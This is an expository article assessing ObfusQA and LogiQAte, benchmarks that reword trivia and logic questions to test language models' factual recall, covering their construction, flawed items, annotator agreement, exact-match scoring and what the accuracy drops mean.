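# Obfuscated trivia questions as a test of factual recall in language models

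## Why reword a question the model can already answer

Closed-book question answering tests whether a language model can answer factual questions from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. The questions are usually short, like "Who invented the telephone?", and each has one accepted answer. Some researchers now reword such questions to make them longer and harder to follow, while trying to keep the answer the same. *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) combined three of these forms of rewording in a question set called ObfusQA. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost more than half of its accuracy on the reworded questions, but it is hard to work out what such a loss means.

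### What it means for a model to hold a fact

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. If enough of that text links Bell with the telephone, the model will tend to produce "Bell" where the context calls for it. Parametric knowledge means the facts a model can produce this way, from its parameters alone.

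Nobody can reliably read such a fact off the numbers, so researchers mostly infer it from behaviour. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw a useful line between a fact that a model has stored and a fact that it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put every question about them to each model eight times. A question's grade is the share of right answers among those that a grader could mark right or wrong:

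g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of two easy tasks. In the first, it continues the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In the second, it gets the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. The model *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on each of four questions asked without the passage. These questions test the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each.

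TriviaQA is the standard example of a plain test. Joshi and colleagues published it in 2017 as a reading-comprehension set that paired quiz questions with documents, and later researchers used the questions without the documents. The full evaluation set has 17,944 questions, according to *Co-LMLM* (2026), a paper on language models with an external memory. Ghosh and colleagues took most of their starting questions from TriviaQA.

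### One question in four wordings

A base question is a plain factual question, such as "Who invented the telephone?" An obfuscated question is a rewording meant to be harder to understand while keeping the same correct answer, here Alexander Graham Bell. Ghosh and colleagues make three obfuscated versions of this question.

The first change, Named-Entity Indirection (NEI), replaces the usual name of a person, place or thing with an indirect reference, which is a description or another name. For example, an NEI question asks for the "ingenious person who gifted us with the ability to converse audibly" over long distances. The model must identify the telephone, the unnamed bridge entity, before it can recall that Bell invented it.

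Distractor Indirection (DI) keeps the description and adds distractors, material that points towards a particular wrong answer. In the telephone example, the inventor is now working in 1876 "amidst competitors like Thomas Edison, Nikola Tesla, and others". Edison and Tesla are plausible wrong answers because both are famous for electrical work.

Contextual Overload (CO) adds noise to the description, meaning material that is irrelevant to the answer and does not suggest any particular wrong one. The CO version of the telephone question adds remarks about a convergence of electrical innovations and about advances in Europe. Edison appears in this version too, so the example mixes noise with a distractor. Added text does not always make a question harder, since the year 1876 gives anyone who can date the telephone a clue that the shorter NEI version lacks.

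### Reasons for asking the hard way

Ghosh and colleagues explain the purpose of rewording by comparing it to a job interview. A panel suspects that the candidate has memorised answers to the obvious questions, so it asks for the same information in a roundabout way to see how deep the candidate's knowledge goes. The analogy is fair but incomplete, because a candidate can also fail such an interview by losing track of the question.

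The worry about memorised answers has some basis. In the "reversal curse", a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk) may fail when the question gives the club and asks for the band. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without written reasoning, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 tested, so the models had encoded the link but had trouble recalling it.

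Ordinary rephrasing, by contrast, made no significant difference when the same team ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded closely after Wikipedia with more natural versions. This is fairly strong evidence that large models of 2025 do not store facts under only one wording. But replacing "telephone" with a riddle about audible conversation changes a question much more than natural rephrasing does, and these tests do not settle how such a change affects recall.

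A second reason is that test questions and their answers can leak into training data, because both are on the public internet. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a public benchmark of 1,000 short questions, the research institute Epoch AI says it suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was exposed to the test during training. A model trained on a question and its answer has in a sense learned that fact, but its score is no longer a good measure of how well it knows facts outside the test. Newly reworded questions avoid this problem until someone publishes them too.

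People also ask indirect questions in ordinary use, often because they don't know the name of a film or building but remember what the film was about or what the building looks like. Even benchmarks of plain questions contain some indirect references. For example, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker). Real users rarely write like the CO version of the telephone question, so ordinary use is a much better reason to include indirect references than to add many red herrings.

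ObfusQA combines two earlier test designs, one that adds misleading text and one that tests recall without a source paragraph. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading-comprehension systems, which find an answer in a paragraph supplied with the question. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question without answering it, and the systems' scores fell steeply. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, which supplies no paragraph. It gives a model a factual statement with one entity missing and checks whether the model fills the gap correctly. *Co-LMLM* uses 11,615 such statements from T-REx, a part of LAMA, each with the gap at the end. Jiang and colleagues (2020) and Elazar and colleagues (2021) then showed that the choice of prompt or paraphrase affected which facts models recalled. The systems tested in 2017 and 2019 have long been superseded, and their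 scores can't be used to judge current models.

### Five explanations of a wrong answer

Suppose a model gets one of the reworded telephone questions wrong. There are at least five ways this could have happened.

1. The model never had the fact. The obvious check is to ask the base question, though one right answer may be luck. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, count a fact only if the model answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase. Eight small open models passed that check on between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 questions, so for small models plain ignorance explains a great deal. For large ones it explains much less: GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tried.

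2. The model did not work out what the question meant. It holds the link between Bell and the telephone but never got from "converse audibly" to the telephone. Here the check is to ask for the bridge entity separately. If the model names the telephone when asked what the description refers to, and names Bell when asked about the telephone, then the trouble lies in putting the two steps together.

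3. Another answer drew the model away. The particular wrong answer is the evidence here: "Edison" from a prompt that mentions Edison, where the same description without his name yields "Bell". Dutta and colleagues show how strong the pull can be. A simulated user pressed one plausible false answer over as many as four turns, and the small models adopted it in 52% to 96% of the cases where they had passed the two-wording check. For one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers went back to 46 such failures and asked again. With the whole argument still in view the model was right 16 times; with a neutral exchange in its place it was right 42 times. So the fact had mostly survived. The other models tested this way showed no such clear difference, and an insistent user presses much harder than a name dropped in passing, so these rates do not carry over to distractors in a trivia question.

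4. The rewording changed the question. Answer preservation is the requirement that the reworded question still has the base question's answer, and only that answer. The NEI version of the telephone question is open to doubt on this score, because radio also lets people converse audibly over long distances, and a model that named a radio pioneer would have read the sentence correctly. Plain questions have the same trouble on a smaller scale. When Haas and colleagues threw out the non-numeric questions that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed, a set of 1,218 lost 101.

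5. The scorer rejected a correct answer. ObfusQA uses exact match, a rule that accepts an answer only if, after light clean-up, it is identical to a listed one. Stricter or looser rules can move a score without any change in the model: when Haas and colleagues let numerical answers fall within a stated range, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. A fault of this kind matters most if it strikes the reworded questions harder than the base questions, for instance because long questions invite long answers.

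A fall in average accuracy is not enough to distinguish between these five. Even counting the correct answers lost after rewording requires results for each question. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 base questions right and 40 of the reworded ones. All 40 might be among the original 70, or only 10 might be, with the other 30 coming from questions the model missed in plain form. The retention rate, the share of correctly answered base questions that the model still answers correctly after rewording, would be 57% in the first case and 14% in the second.

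Comparing prompting methods also helps explain a low score. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the question and perhaps an instruction about the form of the answer. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 do something similar by default. If solved examples alone fix a low score, the model may have lacked only the expected format. If reasoning fixes it, the model had probably stored the fact, though a model can sometimes reason its way to a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

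### Plain recall in late 2026

TriviaQA no longer separates strong models. In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a harder replacement with 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 55.6, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3, on a measure that averages accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. With search, performance was near perfect. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has released newer models since.

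The 72% is a score on questions selected for difficulty, not the chance that such a model can name the inventor of the telephone. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all missed, and dropped others that all three got right. Similarly, FACTS Parametric, the recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), draws on questions that many users care about, with answers in Wikipedia, but keeps only those that models find hard.

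They also mix memory with willingness to guess. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it answered, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%, but it finished seventh because it answered only 35.5% of the full set. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the bare questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. On 27 August 2026 it began adding a short instruction to guess, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%, and it retired its older scores. Long, contrived questions might well raise refusals too, and a scorer that marks answers only as right or wrong would count those refusals as failures of recall.

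On other recent tests, even the best models score well below the maximum. AA-Omniscience scores models from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with a score of 33. *ListQA* (2026) asks for whole lists of facts, and the best of 34 models scored below 37% in standard use. Supplying the source documents raised scores by 34 to 65 points.

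By contrast, models did well on well-known facts in *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026). The study tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026 on 995 people with some of the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia. The models recognised 93–99% of these people. For those they recognised, they gave the right occupation 91–93% of the time, the right age bracket 97–99% and the right country 87–88%. The task was easy in that the people were very famous and the models chose from short lists of categories. The models also falsely recognised 5–20% of the made-up names that the researchers mixed in, so some of the recognition was spurious. Every prompt in this part of the study supplied the person's name, which an indirect reference leaves out.

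## ObfusQA: how the questions are made and whether they keep their answers

ObfusQA starts from 256 base questions. They come from TriviaQA, except for a small number from GKToday, a website for people preparing for government exams. Each question has three rewordings, so the full set has 1,024 questions. Ghosh and colleagues presented ObfusQA in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources.

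Only some of the examples that Ghosh and colleagues print meet the requirement of answer preservation, which is that a reworded question must have the same answer as the base question and no other.

### How a question gets its three versions

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote the first draft of every rewording. The researchers gave it the base question and a prompt for the version they wanted, and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.75. At that setting the same prompt can produce a different question on each run, so anyone who reruns the prompts will get a somewhat different ObfusQA.

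Under the CO prompt, Gemini first replaces the named entities in the question with indirect references, which may be synonyms, pronouns, definitions or family relations. It then adds irrelevant details, "red herring facts" and a setting in time or place, and restructures the question to make the reader think harder. The DI prompt also uses indirect references, but it limits the extra context to a short phrase and includes distractors, which can be related topics or plausible wrong answers. In the NEI version, the indirect references are the main change.

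Some of these instructions make it harder to keep the answer the same. When a pronoun replaces a name, a question about "his" real first name has no answer unless something else in it identifies the man. Under the CO prompt, the setting in time or place should require "a more specific answer", although the answer is supposed to stay the same. One of the sample distractors in the DI prompt is itself a question, "Was Hamlet published the same year as Romeo and Juliet?", which calls for a yes or a no.

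The versions also differ in length. Base questions average 11.6 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), NEI versions 41.9, DI versions 62.3 and CO versions 116.1. If a model does worse on CO than on NEI, the cause could be the red herrings or just the length, since CO versions are nearly three times as long on average.

Seven undergraduates from an AI research lab at an Indian university, all of whom had taken relevant courses, then reviewed the questions. They checked whether each rewording still referred to the right entity and asked for the same information, and whether Gemini had introduced any inaccuracies. They made small edits where they found a problem. When two annotators disagreed, a third compared their readings with the base question and its answer, and decided which was more faithful.

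The weak point of this review is that the reviewers could see the base question and the answer. Someone who has just read "What is the capital of Australia?" will easily take a vague question about an Australian city to mean the same thing. A more informative test would give the reworded question alone to a person with a search engine and see what answer they find. The review that Ghosh and colleagues describe has no such blind step.

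### What a kappa of 0.862 means

As evidence that the review was reliable, Ghosh and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.862 between two annotators. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items to which both people gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that p_e is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two people use each label and adding up the products. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed.

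Ghosh and colleagues describe their result as "strong agreement (86.2%)", which treats kappa as if it were p_o. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose each annotator accepts 90% of the questions and rejects 10%. By chance they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of them. A kappa of 0.862 would then mean that they actually agreed on 0.82 + 0.862 × 0.18, or about 97.5%. If they had agreed on only 86.2%, kappa would have been about 0.23. The real figure for ObfusQA could be quite different, because Ghosh and colleagues give neither p_o nor p_e.

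So the mistake makes the annotators look less consistent than they were. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify shoulder fractures, notes that kappa is always below raw agreement unless agreement is total. It uses the common verbal scale that labels values of 0.81 and above "almost perfect", but describes the categories as arbitrary.

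The annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because they also agree when both overlook the same fault. This is quite likely when both know the intended answer.

### True detail and false detail

Ghosh and colleagues say that CO adds irrelevant but true information, yet they instructed Gemini to "include incorrect facts that might seem plausible". Annotators then had to look for and remove inaccuracies that Gemini had introduced, even though the prompt called for them.

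Some false details got through in both CO and NEI versions. One CO version of the Canberra question wrongly places Australia's highest court outside the capital; the High Court is in Canberra. The NEI version of "Who wrote the novel Gentlemen Prefer Blondes?" (Anita Loos) gives the author a family tie, through a granddaughter, to the creator of the books about a young wizard. This must be J. K. Rowling, and the tie appears to be invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Lauren Weisberger, DeepSeek R1 answered Dodie Smith and o3-mini answered Gregory Maguire, while GPT-4o answered correctly.

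A reader can skip added detail that is true but irrelevant, whereas a false detail about the answer conflicts with the other clues, and the reader has to decide which part of the question to disbelieve. That may be worth testing, but a model could fail this test even if it has learned the fact.

### Rewordings that lose the answer

In the main text of the paper, the DI version of the Canberra question asks whether "the principal federal city" has more people than a city known for horse racing (Melbourne), or rivals one known for its harbour (Sydney). It doesn't ask which city is the capital. The correct response is that Canberra is smaller than either. A model that said so would have understood the question, but it would be marked wrong because the only accepted answer is "Canberra".

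The appendix has a longer version of the same question, which ends by asking what name the city has on official maps. This wording mostly fixes the problem, so whether the question is sound depends largely on which version the models received.

The NEI version of "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" can't be repaired that way. It isn't quite grammatical, but it seems to ask how the diameter of the largest body in the solar system compares with the Earth's circumference. For Jupiter, the answer would be roughly three and a half times. The description also doesn't identify Jupiter, because the largest "celestial body" in the solar system is the Sun.

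The DI and CO versions of the Jupiter question do ask for the planet, but each adds a second question. In the DI version, it is whether the planet is larger than Neptune or Uranus, and in the CO version, whether it is mostly solid rock. A model that answers both questions in the DI version might reply "Jupiter, and yes, it is larger than both", which exact-match scoring would mark as wrong.

The wording of the CO version of the Anita Loos question excludes the right answer. It ends by acknowledging that the author's "contemporary, Anita Loos," was also a significant literary figure, so the author must be someone else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Edith Wharton and GPT-4o answered Evelyn Waugh, both of whom were writing at the time. DeepSeek R1 answered Lorelei Lee, the novel's heroine, so it had evidently identified the book. Only o3-mini answered Anita Loos, which was scored as correct.

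The CO version of "What is the smallest country in the world?" has a similar fault. It describes a state smaller than the gardens of "the aforementioned pontifical enclave", which can only be the Vatican. No country is that small, but GPT-4o still gave the expected answer, Vatican City. A model can therefore give the expected answer despite an impossible clue, so subtracting the number of faulty questions from the number of wrong answers doesn't give the number of real failures.

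### Rewordings that give the answer away

Other rewordings make the question easier. The answer to "What is Bruce Willis' real first name?" is Walter. The NEI version describes him as the actor who played John McClane, says that another part of his name "sounds similar to Walter", and asks for his first name. A model could answer correctly by copying "Walter", the only first name in the question besides the film character's.

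The same item is also ambiguous. Strictly speaking, a name that sounds similar to Walter is a different name from Walter. The rewording also drops the word "real", and the actor is generally known as Bruce. Ghosh and colleagues counted "Bruce" as an error when o3-mini gave that answer.

A list of options can help too. The CO version of the Willis question ends by asking whether the birth name was Arnold, Walter or Bruno, so a model that guesses from the list has a one-in-three chance of being right. The list did not help here. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini both chose Arnold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Sylvester and GPT-4o answered Bruce. Because the question's background mentions so many action stars, the options may well have been a distraction as well as a hint.

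The clearest example of a list that makes a question easier is in the DI version of "What is the largest ocean on Earth?" It asks for the largest ocean compared with the Atlantic, Indian, Arctic and Southern oceans. That leaves only the Pacific, so anyone who can name the five oceans can answer by elimination, without knowing which is largest.

Several of the supposed distractors work this way because the question labels them as wrong. In the CO version of a question about the Moon, the answer "is not Phobos or Deimos". The appendix version of the Canberra CO question dismisses claims that the capital is Sydney or Melbourne, the two mistakes a person would most likely make. It also places the city in the Australian Capital Territory, which comes close to stating the answer.

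The CO version of "In which country was Emilio Estevez born?" opens with "In the nation renowned for its Hollywood heart", and all four models whose answers appear in the paper said the United States.

### Sound items, and the limits of examples

Many of the printed questions keep their original answers. For example, the NEI version of "Who painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel?" asks which artist received the commission to adorn the Vatican's most sacred chamber, known for biblical scenes "across its uppermost surface". The reader has to work out that the chamber is the Sistine Chapel and the surface is its ceiling, but the only reasonable answer is still Michelangelo.

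The DI version of the Estevez question is also sound. It asks in what nation Martin Sheen's eldest child was born, and the wording supports only one answer. The model must identify Emilio Estevez and then recall his birthplace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the base question correctly but answered "Spain" to this version. ObfusQA is meant to find this kind of mistake, though one item isn't enough to tell whether the model misidentified the child or confused his birthplace with the family's Spanish roots.

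A rewording can keep its answer and still change which fact it tests. The CO version of the Sistine Chapel question describes the painter as a man "renowned for sculpting David". Michelangelo is still the only correct answer, but a model can get it from the statue, so a correct response no longer shows that the model recalled who painted the ceiling. The extra clues in a long question make such shortcuts more likely. They would raise scores, which is the opposite of the effect of the faulty items above.

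One of the oddities in the paper is probably a layout mistake. In a table of sample answers, the DI and CO entries for "What is the chemical symbol for silver?" repeat the two questions about the largest ocean, with "Ag" as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer. This mix-up would be serious if it were also in the dataset, but it could easily have come from careless copying into the table.

None of this gives an error rate for ObfusQA, because the paper prints rewordings of only about a dozen of the 256 base questions. Ghosh and colleagues chose these to illustrate particular points, and for several tables they mostly picked questions that the models had answered correctly, which probably favours sound or easy items. To estimate the rate, someone would have to draw a random sample from the 768 rewordings and check each sampled one without looking at the base question first. If 20 out of 100 were faulty,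 the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 28%.

The examples show that the review let through faults that a careful reader can spot. These questions were looked at again when they were put in the paper, so it would be surprising if the rest of the dataset had no such faults.

### Rewordings that logic can check

Somebody always has to judge whether two wordings of a trivia question ask for the same thing. Nobody can prove that "the ability to converse audibly across long distances" means the telephone, since that depends on ordinary usage and on what else has been invented. Puzzles don't require this kind of judgment. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), from much the same research group, applies the group's idea to puzzles in a second dataset, LogiQAte. The paper was published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The dataset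 has 1,108 questions: 272 on formal logic, 300 on family relationships, 284 on number series and 252 on directions.

The direction puzzles show what a proof of answer preservation looks like. In one base puzzle a traveller walks 5 km north and then 3 km east. In a reworded version the traveller walks 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. Adding up each axis gives

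north: 6 − 6 + 5 = 5 km

east: 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 km

Both travellers end up √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.83 km from the start, in the same direction. Confirming this doesn't require an annotator's judgment, and the same is true for any detour whose steps cancel out.

For the logic puzzles, the researchers used rules that turn a statement into an equivalent one. For example, "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-4o applied at least four such rules to each premise, and Prover9, a program that searches for formal proofs, checked the results. But Prover9 works on formulas, while the tested models receive English sentences, so people still have to judge whether each sentence matches its formula, and errors can occur at this step.

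One of the paper's own examples is not logically equivalent to the sentence it rewrites. Borah and colleagues rewrite "Humans are mammals" as a sentence of the form "It is false that if A, then B", where A is that something exists which is not an animal, and B is that some human is not a mammal. In standard logic, denying "if A, then B" asserts A and denies B. Denying B gives back the original claim that all humans are mammals, but asserting A adds the claim that something exists which is not an animal. The added claim is true, but it doesn't follow from "Humans are mammals".

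In another logic puzzle, a faulty rewording changes the answer. The original premise says that any game selling more than a million copies will enter the Top 10 list. The reworded premise makes such sales "a necessity" for staying on the list, so a game could sell that many and still not be listed. GPT-5 pointed this out and concluded that the Legend of Zelda's sales did not put it in the Top 10. Borah and colleagues score this as an error and say that the model reversed the implication, but GPT-5 read the premise correctly as printed.

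For the family puzzles, GPT-4o took Gemini's place and replaced one relationship word at a time using a fixed table. Two annotators checked the results, without a prover. Some of the table's entries are doubtful, such as "father's grandson" for "son", since a father's grandson could be a nephew. In one printed puzzle, a speaker, V, points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather. The expected answer is that the boy is V's brother. The harder version replaces "grandfather" with "greatgrandfather's only grandson", which is the table's entry for "father". This moves the puzzle down a generation, so the boy is V's son if V is a man. GPT-5 answered "son" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was still "brother".

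The annotators reached a kappa of 0.90 on these family puzzles and 0.89 on the reworded logic puzzles, both higher than ObfusQA's. Two human evaluators scored up to 99% on average on both the base and the reworded questions, which is some evidence that faults like these are rare. If the evaluators worked without seeing the expected answers, they would have been very unlikely to score that high if many of the questions were faulty.

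But the faults seem to be more common in questions that models get wrong. The paper analyses one GPT-5 failure for each of the four types of puzzle. Two are the Top 10 and great-grandfather items. In the third, the rewording omits the fact that two walkers set off in opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both started north and concluded that they would meet after 4 km instead of 3. Only the fourth failure, on a number series, was clearly the model's own mistake. GPT-5 worked out that the missing term was 31, but then continued the series past its end and answered 141.

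## ObfusQA: what the models scored and what the scores mean

All seven models that Ghosh and colleagues tested did much worse on the reworded questions. In the zero-shot runs, which had 256 questions of each type, GPT-4o correctly answered 174 base questions (67.97%), 119 NEI versions (46.48%), 66 DI versions (25.78%) and 77 CO versions (30.08%).

Five models answered the full set of questions. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, were given only 100 because of the cost. In the table, the first four columns give zero-shot scores in percent. The last three columns give the average of the NEI, DI and CO scores under each of the three prompts.

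| Model (year) | Base | NEI | DI | CO | Reworded, zero-shot | Reworded, few-shot | Reworded, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 67.97 | 46.48 | 25.78 | 30.08 | 34.1 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 78.91 | 36.72 | 26.17 | 35.16 | 32.7 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 75.69 | 43.14 | 29.80 | 32.55 | 35.2 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 57.81 | 31.64 | 23.05 | 23.44 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
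| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 72.27 | 44.92 | 32.03 | 36.72 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 71.25 | 42.30 | 28.45 | 33.90 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 47.3 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 69.80 | 40.85 | 27.60 | 32.40 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 39.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the best zero-shot average on the reworded questions, and it also wrote their first drafts. Ghosh and colleagues take its many failures as a sign of limited "self-awareness". But Gemini was given the base question when it wrote each draft, and a model keeps no memory between conversations, so it answered the reworded questions in the same position as the other six models.

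### Length, distractors and chance

Question length alone does not explain the errors. CO questions are nearly twice as long as DI ones, yet DI scores are lower in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt, by about 4 points on average. The exception is o3-mini with the chain-of-thought prompt, where the two scores differ by 0.2 points.

The four-point gap is too small to show that distractors do more harm than noise. On 256 questions, four points is about ten questions, so ten DI items as faulty as the Canberra one, which never asks for the capital, could produce the whole gap. Because the models drew on the same pool of questions, they would all have trouble with the same ten, which makes their agreement in 20 out of 21 cases weaker evidence than it appears.

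The average zero-shot score falls further from NEI to DI, by 13 points. In the telephone example, the DI question is the NEI question with distractors added, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the distractors. But in many of the other printed items, each version has its own description. The NEI question about Emilio Estevez calls his father the narrator of "Apocalypse Now", while the DI question names Martin Sheen.

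The wrong answers are better evidence, since a model misled by a distractor should repeat it. Ghosh and colleagues print four models' answers to three sets of questions. Six of the twelve DI answers are wrong, and none is a name or place mentioned in the question. For example, the DI question about *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* mentions that Elinor Glyn is mistakenly given credit, but the two models that got it wrong both answered Edith Wharton. Six answers are very few, but they don't look like the mistakes that distractors are supposed to cause.

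Sampling error is another reason for caution, as a different 256 questions would have given somewhat different scores. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points either way on 256 questions and 9 points on 100. GPT-4o's fall from 68% to 26% is far larger than that, but most of the differences between models on the reworded questions are within the margin. For example, GPT-4o's zero-shot lead over Gemini on NEI is four questions.

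The scores for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini have an extra problem. One pass over 100 questions can only give whole percentages, yet R1 has 71.25% on the base questions and o3-mini has 40.85% on NEI. These numbers must be averages over several passes, or come from a different number of questions, and Ghosh and colleagues don't explain which. The other five models' scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions. (Llama's zero-shot scores fit a total of 255, so one question probably dropped out.)

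### Stated averages and printed scores

Ghosh and colleagues also report that GPT-4o lost 56% of its base accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, Llama 3.3 70B 44%, GPT-4o mini 57% and Gemini 55%. Averaging their printed scores over the three rewordings and three prompts gives losses of 48%, 52%, 54%, 52% and 48%, in the same order. By this calculation, Llama has the largest loss of the five instead of the smallest, and GPT-4o's loss is slightly below half.

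The paper's figures for lost accuracy don't all seem to come from the same calculation. Its figures for Claude (49%), R1 (50%) and o3-mini (49%) match the fall from base to DI with the chain-of-thought prompt, but the same calculation would give 62% for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama. The paper's 56% for GPT-4o instead matches that model's zero-shot fall from base to CO. The claim that models lose roughly half their accuracy still holds, but the stated percentages are not a reliable basis for ranking them.

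The paper's summary of the prompts also reports an average advantage of 8–12% for chain of thought over few-shot prompting, but on the reworded questions the seven models' average rises only about 3 points, from 37.1% to 40.0%. That gain is just under 8% of the few-shot score, so the reported range may refer to relative gains. Among individual models, Claude gained 10 points and R1 nearly 8, while Gemini and o3-mini each lost between 1 and 2.

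### A chain-of-thought prompt that hides the chain

The chain-of-thought prompt requests reasoning and also describes the model as an expert on "complex and obfuscated" questions. It includes instructions to find the core query by "stripping away any added layers of indirection", along with irrelevant details and red herrings, and then to reverse any transformations and recover the original meaning. The prompt thus provides both a warning that the question is disguised and a method for removing the disguise, which people who ask roundabout questions in real life don't supply.

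The prompt ends with a request for the final answer only, "without showing any internal reasoning". This defeats much of the purpose, because a model can only build on steps it has written down. If GPT-4o complied, it wrote no steps, and any improvement came from the warning or the instruction about the form of the answer.

This prompt helped GPT-4o most on the base questions, which have no obfuscation to remove. Its score there rose from 68% to 84%, or 42 more correct answers, while its scores on the three rewordings rose by 7 to 9 points each. The request for a concise answer probably explains much of the gain on base questions, since short answers are more likely to match the answer key. If so, some of GPT-4o's zero-shot errors were correct answers in the wrong form. But Claude and Llama did slightly worse on base questions with the prompt, so this can't have been a problem for all the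 models.

R1 and o3-mini are a better test of whether reasoning helps, because they reason under every prompt. Their zero-shot scores on the reworded questions are about average among the models tested. That is surprising if the questions are sound, since reasoning should help a model work out what a description refers to. Calderon and colleagues found that it also helps models recall facts they can't produce directly. The average scores may mean that many of the remaining errors come from faulty questions or from the scoring, but the evidence is weak because it covers only 100 questions and two models.

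### How many known answers were lost

Let a be the share of base questions that a model gets right, b the share of reworded questions it gets right, and x the share of items where it gets both right. The retention rate is x / a.

Ghosh and colleagues publish a and b but not x. The overlap x can't be larger than either a or b, and it can't be smaller than a + b − 1, because the two sets of correct answers have to fit into the same 256 items. This gives

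max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ retention rate ≤ min(a, b) / a

GPT-4o got 174 base questions and 119 NEI questions right in the zero-shot runs. These add up to 293, which is 37 more than the 256 items, so it got at least 37 items right in both forms, and at most 119. Its retention rate on NEI is therefore between 21% (37/174) and 68% (119/174). On DI the two counts add up to only 240, so the overlap could be zero, and the range is 0% to 38%. On CO it is 0% to 44%.

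The upper limits are the useful ones. GPT-4o missed the DI version of at least 62% of the base questions it had answered correctly. Not knowing the facts can't explain most of those misses, unless GPT-4o had guessed the base answers. The lower limits are very unlikely, because a model would have to do well on the rewordings of the same questions it had missed in plain form. The true rates are probably near the top of each range, though a model could succeed on only the reworded version if that version gives the answer away.

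The range is narrower when the base score is high. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 216 base questions and 143 NEI questions, so its retention rate is between 48% and 66%.

*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, reports this kind of figure directly. Its "distraction rate" is the share of previously correct answers that turn wrong when the researchers add irrelevant text, so it equals 1 minus the retention rate. Doing the same for ObfusQA would only require matching each model's answers item by item. Asking every base question twice would also help estimate how many of the apparent losses come from models changing their answers between identical runs rather than from rewording.

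### What exact match rejects

ObfusQA's exact-match rule ignores only differences in capital letters, punctuation and spaces. Ghosh and colleagues give an example where the correct answer is "Pope" and "Pope, and his relative" counts as wrong. That is defensible, because the model has added a second person.

The exact-match rule is harder to defend when the extra words in an answer do no harm. The DI question about the Moon says that a certain group calls it "that thing in the sky", and GPT-4o replied "Moon, that white thing". A human marker would accept this, but it fails an exact match unless the key contains the whole phrase. The base question asks only for the name of the Earth's natural satellite, so it gives the model no reason to add those words. Extra wording in a reworded question can therefore carry over into a correct answer and make it fail.

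The answer to another item is "Duck". Llama 3.1 8B answered "A Mandarin duck" to the NEI version. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as close to the correct answer, but exact match scores answers only as right or wrong.

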